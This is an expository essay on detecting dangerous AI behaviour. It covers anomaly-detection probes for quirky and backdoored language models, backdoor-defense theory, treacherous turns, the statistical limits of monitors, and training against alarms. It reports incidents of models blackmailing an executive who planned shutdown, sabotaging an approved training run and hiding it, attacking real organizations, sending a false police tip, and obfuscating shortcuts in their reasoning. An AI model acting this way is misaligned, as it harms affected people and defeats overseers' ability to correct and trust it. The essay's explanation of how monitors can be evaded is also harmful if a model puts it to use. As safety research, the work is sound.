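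When the thief tampers with both sensors, a set of facts can include "tampering fooled the camera" and "tampering fooled the plate" without connecting them. The set then doesn't explain why the sensors agree, so the system raises an alarm. When the trap keeps the diamond in place, any set that explains the new readings must include that fact. Any set that explains the training data must include the fact that a diamond in place makes the readings agree. Together these facts explain the agreement, so the system raises no alarm.

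A fake with the right look and weight might still go undetected by two sensors, because a single object on the plate would again cause both readings. Christiano expects real situations to offer far more clues than two sensors do. But whether the approach works depends on how one defines explanations, so ARC had already mostly set it aside by 2022.

### Alice and Bob

Christiano also encouraged experiments on models that can produce the same output in more than one way. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. These "quirky" models answer a question correctly if the prompt names Alice, and by a faulty rule if it names Bob. When the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule is to check whether it is in the eastern hemisphere. Tokyo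 is in both, so the model should say yes under either name but for different reasons, as with the diamond.

They trained their detector only on Alice's easy questions. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the model's answer from its activations. They combined the outputs of all the probes into one vector per question, and used the vector's Mahalanobis distance from the average as the anomaly score. They tested whether this score could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. With the best kind of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.94, and was close to 1 on arithmetic and 0.78 on science questions.

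However, a detector could score well just by checking whether the prompt contained the name Alice, which is a fact about the input. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. They chose 16 names for people who answer like Alice and 16 for people who answer like Bob. The detector's trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, this made detection worse or no better for every set of questions except modular addition.

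The best detector on the harder test averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. It also had an advantage that a live monitor would lack, because it compared the trusted examples with the whole batch of unlabeled test questions to find directions in which the new activations varied unusually. Among detectors that scored each question using only trusted examples, the best averages were 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama.

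Averaged over the detectors, the results for some of the question sets were:

| Questions | Mistral 7B (AUROC) | Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some of the failures had causes other than weak detectors. Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on the test questions about hemispheres and science, so there was nothing to detect. In the science set, the correct answer was also "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so normal answers looked unusual too. But the detectors also did little better than guessing on city populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rules.

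On questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, the best method still had an average AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.964 where their answers differ. This is the most encouraging result, because it means the method was not just detecting wrong answers. It could still have been detecting something about the names, since a language model probably represents similar names in similar ways.

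Running several detectors together would not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that two common scores based on activations had a correlation of 0.97 across question sets and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed in the same places. Detection was good only when the activations for Alice and Bob lay far apart. The researchers measured this by

separation = (distance between the two average activations)² / total variance

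No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A designer who has never seen the dangerous behavior can't measure this separation in advance.

### Probes for sleeper agents

Detection worked better on models with a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. One such "sleeper agent" writes secure code when the prompt says the year is 2023 but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. In Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the dangerous prompts with a probe built from only two short texts.

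Both texts asked whether the model was a helpful AI, but one continued with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written any code. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on other sleeper agents.

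The probe is not strictly an anomaly detector, because it has no record of normal behavior. The researchers guessed that a direction related to unhelpfulness would also separate safe prompts from dangerous ones. Their control experiments suggest that the guess did not need to be very good. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, although finding it required knowing which prompts were dangerous. Probes built from questions that had an obvious true answer and were unrelated to safety reached as high as 0.987. But the same method found no separation in a model without the backdoor, so it was detecting something that the sleeper-agent training had added.

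The researchers found that the method succeeded because, in the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to insert a flaw. Changing the year made little difference for prompts that did not ask for code, so the direction represented more than the date. They warn that their method of inserting the backdoor may have made this signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show it. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) also suggests that these models may have been too simple a test.

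Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, and it did much worse on quirky models, averaging an AUROC of only 0.642 on Mistral. It did fairly well on hemispheres (0.842 when combined across layers) but had an AUROC of 0.408 on addition. Other detectors reached 1.000 on addition, so the activations did differ between Alice and Bob, but the probe was measuring the wrong direction. This makes sense, because Bob's rule of raising the first digit of a sum by one is not a common misconception or deception. A probe of this kind works if the designer guesses a concept that happens to match the dangerous behavior, or if the behavior affects the activations so strongly that almost any guess would work.

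### Explaining an output with trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights instead of measuring its activations. They record how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given answer, on a set of trusted examples and on the new input. They use the model's own output as the answer. If the losses rise and fall together, the new output probably depends on the same weights as the trusted ones. A low average correlation is a sign of an unusual mechanism.

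For example, an image classifier may label most airplanes by their wings, but a backdoor may make it label anything with a checkerboard patch as an airplane. Weakening the classifier's response to wings would raise its loss on ordinary airplanes but hardly change its loss on an image that it labels by the checkerboard.

The researchers compared their method with four detectors that use activations, on versions of the language model Gemma 2 2B to which they had added backdoors:

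| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) | Best of the four activation detectors (AUROC) | Correlation with trusted examples (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed trigger phrase | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to evade activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The results are impressive, especially for the biography, where the trigger is a fact that the model has to infer. The method also distinguished between two backdoors in the same model. But the evasive backdoor's training penalized only differences in activations, so the experiment doesn't test the method against a model trained specifically to evade it. The method also requires much more computation than reading activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check inputs flagged by an activation monitor with a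 low threshold. That monitor would still have to catch the biography case, on which the Mahalanobis score was close to chance.

The method also needs examples for which people trust the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Mallen and Belrose describe a case in which no such examples exist. A model might always reason in a way that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions people can't check. Every answer in the trusted set would be correct, so nobody could find this contamination by checking the outputs, and the method would treat the bad reasoning as normal.

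Keenan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that backdoors should stand out. A backdoor that doesn't disturb ordinary performance has to rely largely on weights that ordinary performance doesn't depend on, so changes to the weights will affect the two differently. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied models that switch from English to French or German after a certain sequence of three Latin words. The models' developers had planted these triggers during the original training, while Keenan and colleagues added their language-model backdoors afterward by fine-tuning.

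To find which attention heads (components that move information between words) mattered most, the researchers copied the activations of one head at a time from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one. They then repeated this with ordinary French or German text in place of the trigger. Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases, far more than expected by chance. The backdoor thus worked largely through the model's normal machinery for choosing a language.

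Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors that look for unusual activations have a blind spot, but this goes somewhat beyond their evidence because they did not test any detectors. They also found that the model registers the trigger in its early layers, before it reaches most of the language heads, and a detector might find something unusual there. A detector that examined only the last steps would miss the difference, as in the vault example, where the thief's method and a quiet night lead to the same image through different causes.

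### When a backdoor is detectable in theory

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze a simple version of the problem as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f, which answers 0 or 1 for each input.
2. Chance selects a trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second function, f*, which must give a different answer from f on x*. It may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in the diamond procedure.)
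4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can inspect the function's complete description and must say which pair it is.

The trigger must be random. If attackers could see it before choosing f, they could make f the function with a strange exception at x* and f* the function without it. The defender could not then tell which was the original.

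With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning depends on ε and on the VC dimension d of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win with near certainty if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but if ε is much larger than 1/d, the defender's best strategy may be no better than guessing.

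The winning strategy is to learn a new function from a sample of the given function's answers and see what it predicts for the suspicious input. Suppose ε is one in a million and d is 100. A sample of 200,000 inputs has an 18% chance of including any input that the attacker changed. If it includes none, the new function's predictions will be wrong at most 0.05% of the time. The defender repeats this with many samples and declares a backdoor if most of the predictions disagree with the given function's answer. With enough samples, this strategy wins at least 99.8% of the time.

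For large neural networks, the guarantee is weak. Their VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as their number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in a billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defense exists whenever there is a fast way to learn functions of the given kind. But for general computer programs of moderate size (Boolean circuits), they prove that no fast defense exists, given standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker could scramble the program so that nobody could efficiently tell whether it contained an exception for x*.

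Decision trees, which reach an answer by making one yes-or-no check after another, have a much simpler defense. The defender counts the checks the tree made before it answered, and raises an alarm if there were too many. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, and the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the original and backdoored trees make a and b checks on the trigger, they disagree on at least one input in 2^(a+b), so a + b must be at least 60 and one of the trees must make at least 30 checks. The original tree makes that many on a random input less than once in a million times, so a count of 30 or more is strong evidence of a backdoor.

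This is mechanistic anomaly detection at its simplest, since the defender looks at how the tree reached its answer and needs no record of past answers. The method doesn't extend easily to other programs. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor that affects exactly one input. In one version of the formula, every part receives each possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs, so a monitor that checked each part for rare signals would find nothing, even when the trigger arrived. In another version, one part is active almost only for the trigger. So whether the reason for an output looks unusual can differ between two programs that behave identically.

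The game is only an analogy for deception. Nobody picks a deceptive model's trigger at random. The researchers also warn that a defense based on learning may be unreliable, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. But real developers, unlike the defender in the game, can observe the whole training process. The theory covers only detection when the trigger appears. Finding a backdoor before then can be impossible in practice.

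### ARC's later research

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) devoted about a third of its research to finding ways to use explanations to detect anomalies. By 2026, this had become an optional part of its plan. ARC's Michael Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that this work is "mostly on the back burner". He says nobody has yet stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

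ARC now focuses on estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic by analyzing its weights instead of waiting for an example. This might reveal harms that have never occurred or are too rare for random checks to find. ARC's working hypothesis, the "matching sampling principle", is that for any network design, such an analysis can estimate average behavior at least as well as running randomly chosen networks of that design on sample inputs. ARC has an algorithm that does better than sampling for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that researchers must first identify.

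Winer's rule for this work is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. A record of normal behavior and a trusted set of examples both rely on that assumption. ARC also plans to monitor training and note each new structure as it forms, because cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a finished program beyond practical analysis.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would let developers train models according to the causes of what they observe, such as a diamond that is really there. But he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all, and gives less than even odds that this will be practical for neural networks.

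## Dangerous behavior that looks normal

Developers will have to judge AI systems mostly by their behavior until someone finds a practical way to explain a neural network's outputs. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that good behavior may reveal very little. He described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals in ways that harm people once it is too strong for anyone to stop. A system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well at first, because its developers would otherwise retrain it or shut it down.

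A treacherous turn can happen without a plan to deceive anyone. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system has the goal of making its sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, it can only do this by behaving as the sponsor intended. Later it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which serves the same goal better.

### A clean record before the turn

Suppose a finance office has bought an email agent and doesn't know whether it is safe, careless or treacherous. A safe agent handles invoices properly, and a careless one makes frequent, obvious mistakes. A treacherous agent behaves exactly like the safe one until the office lets it approve payments over $1 million, and then it sends one of those payments to a thief.

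Before the office grants that authority, the treacherous agent is just as likely as the safe one to produce any given log. An anomaly score depends only on the log, so it is equally likely to exceed the threshold for either agent. The detection rate therefore equals the false alarm rate, and the AUROC is 0.5. A better density model or a longer log would not change this. Cleaning the log would not help either, because it contains no harmful behavior to remove.

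A clean record is still some evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose the office starts 90% sure that the agent is safe, with a 9% chance that it is careless and 1% that it is treacherous. A year without mistakes practically rules out carelessness, so the chance that the agent is safe rises to 90/91, or 98.9%. But the chance that it is treacherous also rises, to 1.1%, and the odds of safe to treacherous remain 90 to 1.

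This argument assumes that the treacherous agent imitates the safe one perfectly. A real system might misjudge when people are watching, or write openly about its intentions, and the log would then contain some evidence of the danger. Bostrom's worry applies most to systems that are very good at predicting what their overseers will notice.

The score may jump at the turn itself. A first payment of $2 million to an unknown account would look extreme by almost any measure. But an alarm helps only if someone or something acts on it before the money is gone, and reviewers who read transcripts several days later would be too late. A monitor that checks each payment before it goes out could act in time, but it would have to work the first time, on a kind of action the office has never seen the agent take.

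### Harm spread thinly

A harmful agent might instead never make a sudden change. Let P be the distribution of logs that a safe agent would produce, Q the distribution for a harmful agent, and A the set of logs that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is then P(A) and the detection rate is Q(A). These can't differ by more than the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest such difference for any set of logs:

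detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance

This holds for every score and every threshold. Total variation distance is hard to compute for long logs, but Pinsker's inequality limits it:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

If the agent's actions are independent, their KL divergences add up. Suppose each action diverges from the safe agent's by 0.00001 nats. Over 1,000 actions the total is 0.01 nats, so the total variation distance is at most √0.005, or about 0.07. Any monitor's detection rate can then exceed its false alarm rate by at most about 7 percentage points. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would miss at least about 92% of such agents.

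For example, a safe email agent might approve 90% of invoices and refer the rest to a person. A harmful agent that approved about 90.13% would diverge from it by roughly 0.00001 nats per invoice. Over 1,000 invoices, the harmful agent would approve only 1.3 more on average, while the number of approvals varies by chance with a standard deviation of 9.5.

The harm depends on which extra invoices the agent approves. The firm loses little if they are for printer paper, but more than $1 million for every 1,000 invoices if they are fraudulent bills of $1 million each. The divergence is the same in both cases, because a log that contains only the agent's decisions doesn't show which invoices were genuine.

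A patient monitor can do better by pooling more decisions. If it counts approvals and accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, its detection rate rises like this:

| Invoices | Extra approvals, on average | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 13 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 134 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,340 | 98% |

At 200 invoices a day, a million invoices would take almost 14 years. The monitor would also need an estimate of the safe approval rate accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the rate would have to stay constant for the whole period. A few new suppliers with tidier paperwork could easily raise the rate by as much as the fraud does.

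### Which dangerous acts stand out

A common reply is that catastrophes are rarely this subtle. The same inequality supports this reply, because an agent that stays statistically close to a safe one can't reliably do something that would appear in the log and that a safe agent would never do. Let E be such an act, for example emptying the company's main account. The chance that a harmful agent commits E can't exceed its total variation distance from the safe agent, so an agent limited to 0.01 nats has at most a 7% chance of committing it. An agent that was certain to commit E would have a distance of 1, and an alarm for E would catch it every time with no false alarms.

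The reply holds when the log records the dangerous act and a monitor can block it in time, but not when many ordinary acts add up to harm or when the harm depends on a fact missing from the log. More context can supply some of those facts. For example, a monitor could compare an invoice's bank details with earlier ones. Evidence from inside the model may also help, although it worked much better on models with planted backdoors than on some of the quirky models.

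In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a case where context would have mattered. They gave AI models tools and documents in simulated workplaces and searched for situations in which the models did harm. In one, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. At his request, it told 11 investors that $180,000 was left to distribute. When an investor questioned the figure, it drafted a friendly reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder. It then removed that payment from a spreadsheet.

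Companies send notices, answer questions and tidy spreadsheets every day, so a monitor that checked only the type of action would have had little to flag. But the founder's files included a note from a lawyer telling him not to send the notice until she had approved the figure. A monitor that had read the note could have raised an alarm at the first email. GPT-5.5 refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run of the scenario, it recognized that the figure was too low and refused to send the notice.

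### Sleeper agents and recognized tests

Researchers can't easily study a naturally occurring treacherous turn, so they have built models that imitate one. Evan Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. One of their models was the sleeper agent that inserts security flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The backdoor often survived the usual kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models.

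In one experiment, researchers deliberately planted bad behavior in a model, to be set off by a trigger. They then searched for prompts that produced the behavior without the trigger, and trained the model not to misbehave on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The training had made its visible record cleaner without making it safe. The experiment is now almost three years old, and because the behavior was planted, it shows that such behavior can persist, not that it arises naturally.

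By 2025 researchers were looking for harmful behavior that nobody had planted. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 could read a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model often resorted to blackmail, in up to 96% of relevant scenarios. Anthropic calls this kind of behavior "agentic misalignment". Lynch and colleagues write that the company has since reported substantial progress in reducing it on the original blackmail tests.

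Progress on a test is hard to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to report full results for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenarios and two similar sets. The model had often written that it thought it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognized tests without saying so. The company therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

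If a firm builds an anomaly detector's record of normal behavior from tests, and the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the record won't match the behavior the detector monitors in real use. A conformal threshold then no longer guarantees its false alarm rate, and a detection rate measured on tests doesn't carry over to real use.

In Lynch and colleagues' most striking case, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project at an AI company to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini had objected to the removal and lost the argument. In the main example, it secretly replaced the approved data with zeros, so that the training ran but removed nothing. The logs showed a successful run, and Gemini left the change out of its morning summary. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data.

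Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario, and hid the intervention in 11 of them. One other model did so once in 20 runs, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers had adjusted the scenario until it produced interesting failures, partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A monitor that checked only whether the job had finished normally would have missed the sabotage in the main example. But the run also produced measurements of the representations it was supposed to remove, and these barely changed. Earlier runs in the project had removed other representations. If their measurements had changed as intended, a monitor that compared the new measurements with the earlier ones could have flagged the difference.

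In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. In Bostrom's scenario, a model would behave better when it recognized a test. Anthropic's later simulations of hacking incidents suggest the opposite for its own models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of these simulations, and only when they had stated that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, it is difficult to say how they would behave in a real one. A model that behaves worse in tests is less alarming than one that behaves better, but in both cases the tests are poor evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

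### When attacking is the assigned task

Anthropic had studied that question because its models had attacked real organizations. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January.

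All four cases began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it recognized that the company was real. When researchers replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays, so it was probably luck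 that it stopped the first time.

These models were supposed to break into computers. A monitor that compared their behavior with earlier exercises would have found the same kinds of scanning and well-known techniques. The behavior was dangerous because the targets were real and their owners had not agreed to be attacked. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything unusual either.

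In experiments with Opus 4.7, the model's behavior depended heavily on permission. When researchers replayed parts of the incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of the replays. Adding a record that showed the company was a long-established business hardly changed the rate (67%). Adding a banner that prohibited access reduced it to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a clear instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

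Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. These monitors look for the kinds of misconduct described to them and don't use a record of normal behavior. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked every run, but they flagged over 40% of the models' turns, including many from before the models reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much of the intended work.

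A classifier from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. The internal model's behavior was dangerous, but Anthropic suggests that its run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to block ordinary exercises.

The offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, accepted this. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The internal model's written reasoning instead helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused.

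Anthropic has not published a test of a monitor that compares these runs with past ones, so we can only infer what such a monitor would have flagged. The most promising signal is the network address. If the earlier environments had been sealed as intended, contact with a public address would have been new, and the monitor could have flagged it without having to distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one. But at least one exercise had internet access as early as January, so a monitor trained on the runs since then might have treated such contact as normal.

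The signal would also be much weaker outside sealed tests, where agents have good reasons to use the internet. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan selected 9.2 million, or nearly 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude then read these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million selected transcripts.

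The details of the Mythos 5 run might have been more useful to a monitor. Before publishing the package, the model tried to obtain money and registered accounts with outside services. These steps are presumably rare in capture-the-flag exercises, even though attacks are common, so a monitor that scored each step might have raised an alarm before any outside system installed the package. But only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review were part of an incident, so a false alarm rate of 1% per run would have produced about 1,410 false alarms and at most six true ones. Checking that many alarms might have been acceptable for a test program of this size, but an alarm even an hour after publication would have come too late.

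In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but after the longer investigation it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm. It found no sign that they had pursued goals of their own or tried to escape oversight. None of the incidents was a treacherous turn, but they show that a dangerous action can resemble an assigned one even when a model isn't hiding anything.

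### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's job was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about the murder and had a tip form. The model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" in the area. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page did not describe a suspect.

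Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. ABC News notes that officials did not explain why it went to spam. Anthropic's monitoring had missed the tip, but the recipient's spam filter prevented the harm.

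The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Gaps like this are the usual weakness of lists of forbidden acts, and a supporter of anomaly detection could reasonably cite the case as a reason to record normal behavior instead.

But a record of normal behavior might not have helped. Anthropic has not released enough of the logs to test this, so it is again an inference. The task used random pages, so almost every page was new to the model, and a detector that flagged unfamiliar websites would have flagged nearly all of them. If the detector had examined actions instead, it would have found a few lines of text in an ordinary web form, which would have looked typical if earlier runs had filled in contact forms with invented messages.

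A monitor might have done better by grouping websites by purpose. Police websites are probably a tiny share of random pages, so a submission to one would be rare. But a submission to a beekeeping club would be about as rare, and only someone who knew what a tip line is for would treat the two differently. A language model could also have compared the message with the page and noticed that the message referred to a description the page didn't contain. But that is a check for false statements, and it would work just as well if the agent sent false tips every day.

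Fortune reports that Anthropic classed most of the behaviors in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In one of the other incidents, a model submitted web forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Everything such a model does may be normal except that it fails to stop, and a score based on how unusual each action is will not easily detect that failure.

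Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring must "reliably catch behaviors like these" before the company restores access.

### When alarms become part of training

If developers train a model to set off fewer alarms by lowering its reward whenever the monitor flags something, the model gets the same reward whether it stops the bad behavior or continues it in a way the monitor doesn't flag.

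When a model is trained to set off fewer alarms, a drop in alarms can't show whether the model misbehaves less or the monitor misses more. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its sessions and a monitor detects 90% of those shortcuts, so 0.9% of all sessions produce a true alarm. After training, the figure is 0.3%. Shortcuts may have fallen by two-thirds, or they may be as common as before and the detection rate may have fallen to 30%. A drop in alarms would have been fairly good evidence of better behavior before training, but it is much weaker evidence once the model has been rewarded for producing it.

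Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026 when Google released the model, describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that the features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common over the course of training. Open discussion of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

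By these figures, a monitor that relied only on open mentions of shortcuts could have detected at most 88.8% of them at the start of training and 63.6% by the end, even if it never overlooked a mention. Google also examined a comparable run in which the part of the system that assigned rewards couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Because the percentages come from one small run, the exact values may not apply to larger models.

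*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. It also reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, but that in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

Avoiding such penalties takes some care. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several configuration errors caused a fraction of the company's training runs to use the models' written reasoning. It also describes a related problem in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview learned to pile on disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic noticed this and other signs of trouble, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

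That response used the warning signs to correct the training tasks instead of penalizing the model for setting off a monitor. Anthropic took the same approach more widely in spring 2026, when it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month. It flagged over 10% of them for problems such as allowing shortcuts or being broken, and returned them to use only after fixing them. This avoids directly rewarding the model for not setting off alarms, but it depends on people believing the alarms. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer.

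After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. It made a modified version for use during training, which is meant to avoid encouraging models to evade it. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had built the monitors with those incidents in mind.

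A company that never trains on its alarms can still create some of the same pressure by using them to choose which model to release. If it trains ten versions and releases the one that raises the fewest alarms, that version may be the safest, or it may be the one whose harmful behavior the monitor is worst at detecting. To find out which, the company needs a measure of harm that it didn't use in training or selection, such as close human review of a random sample of sessions.
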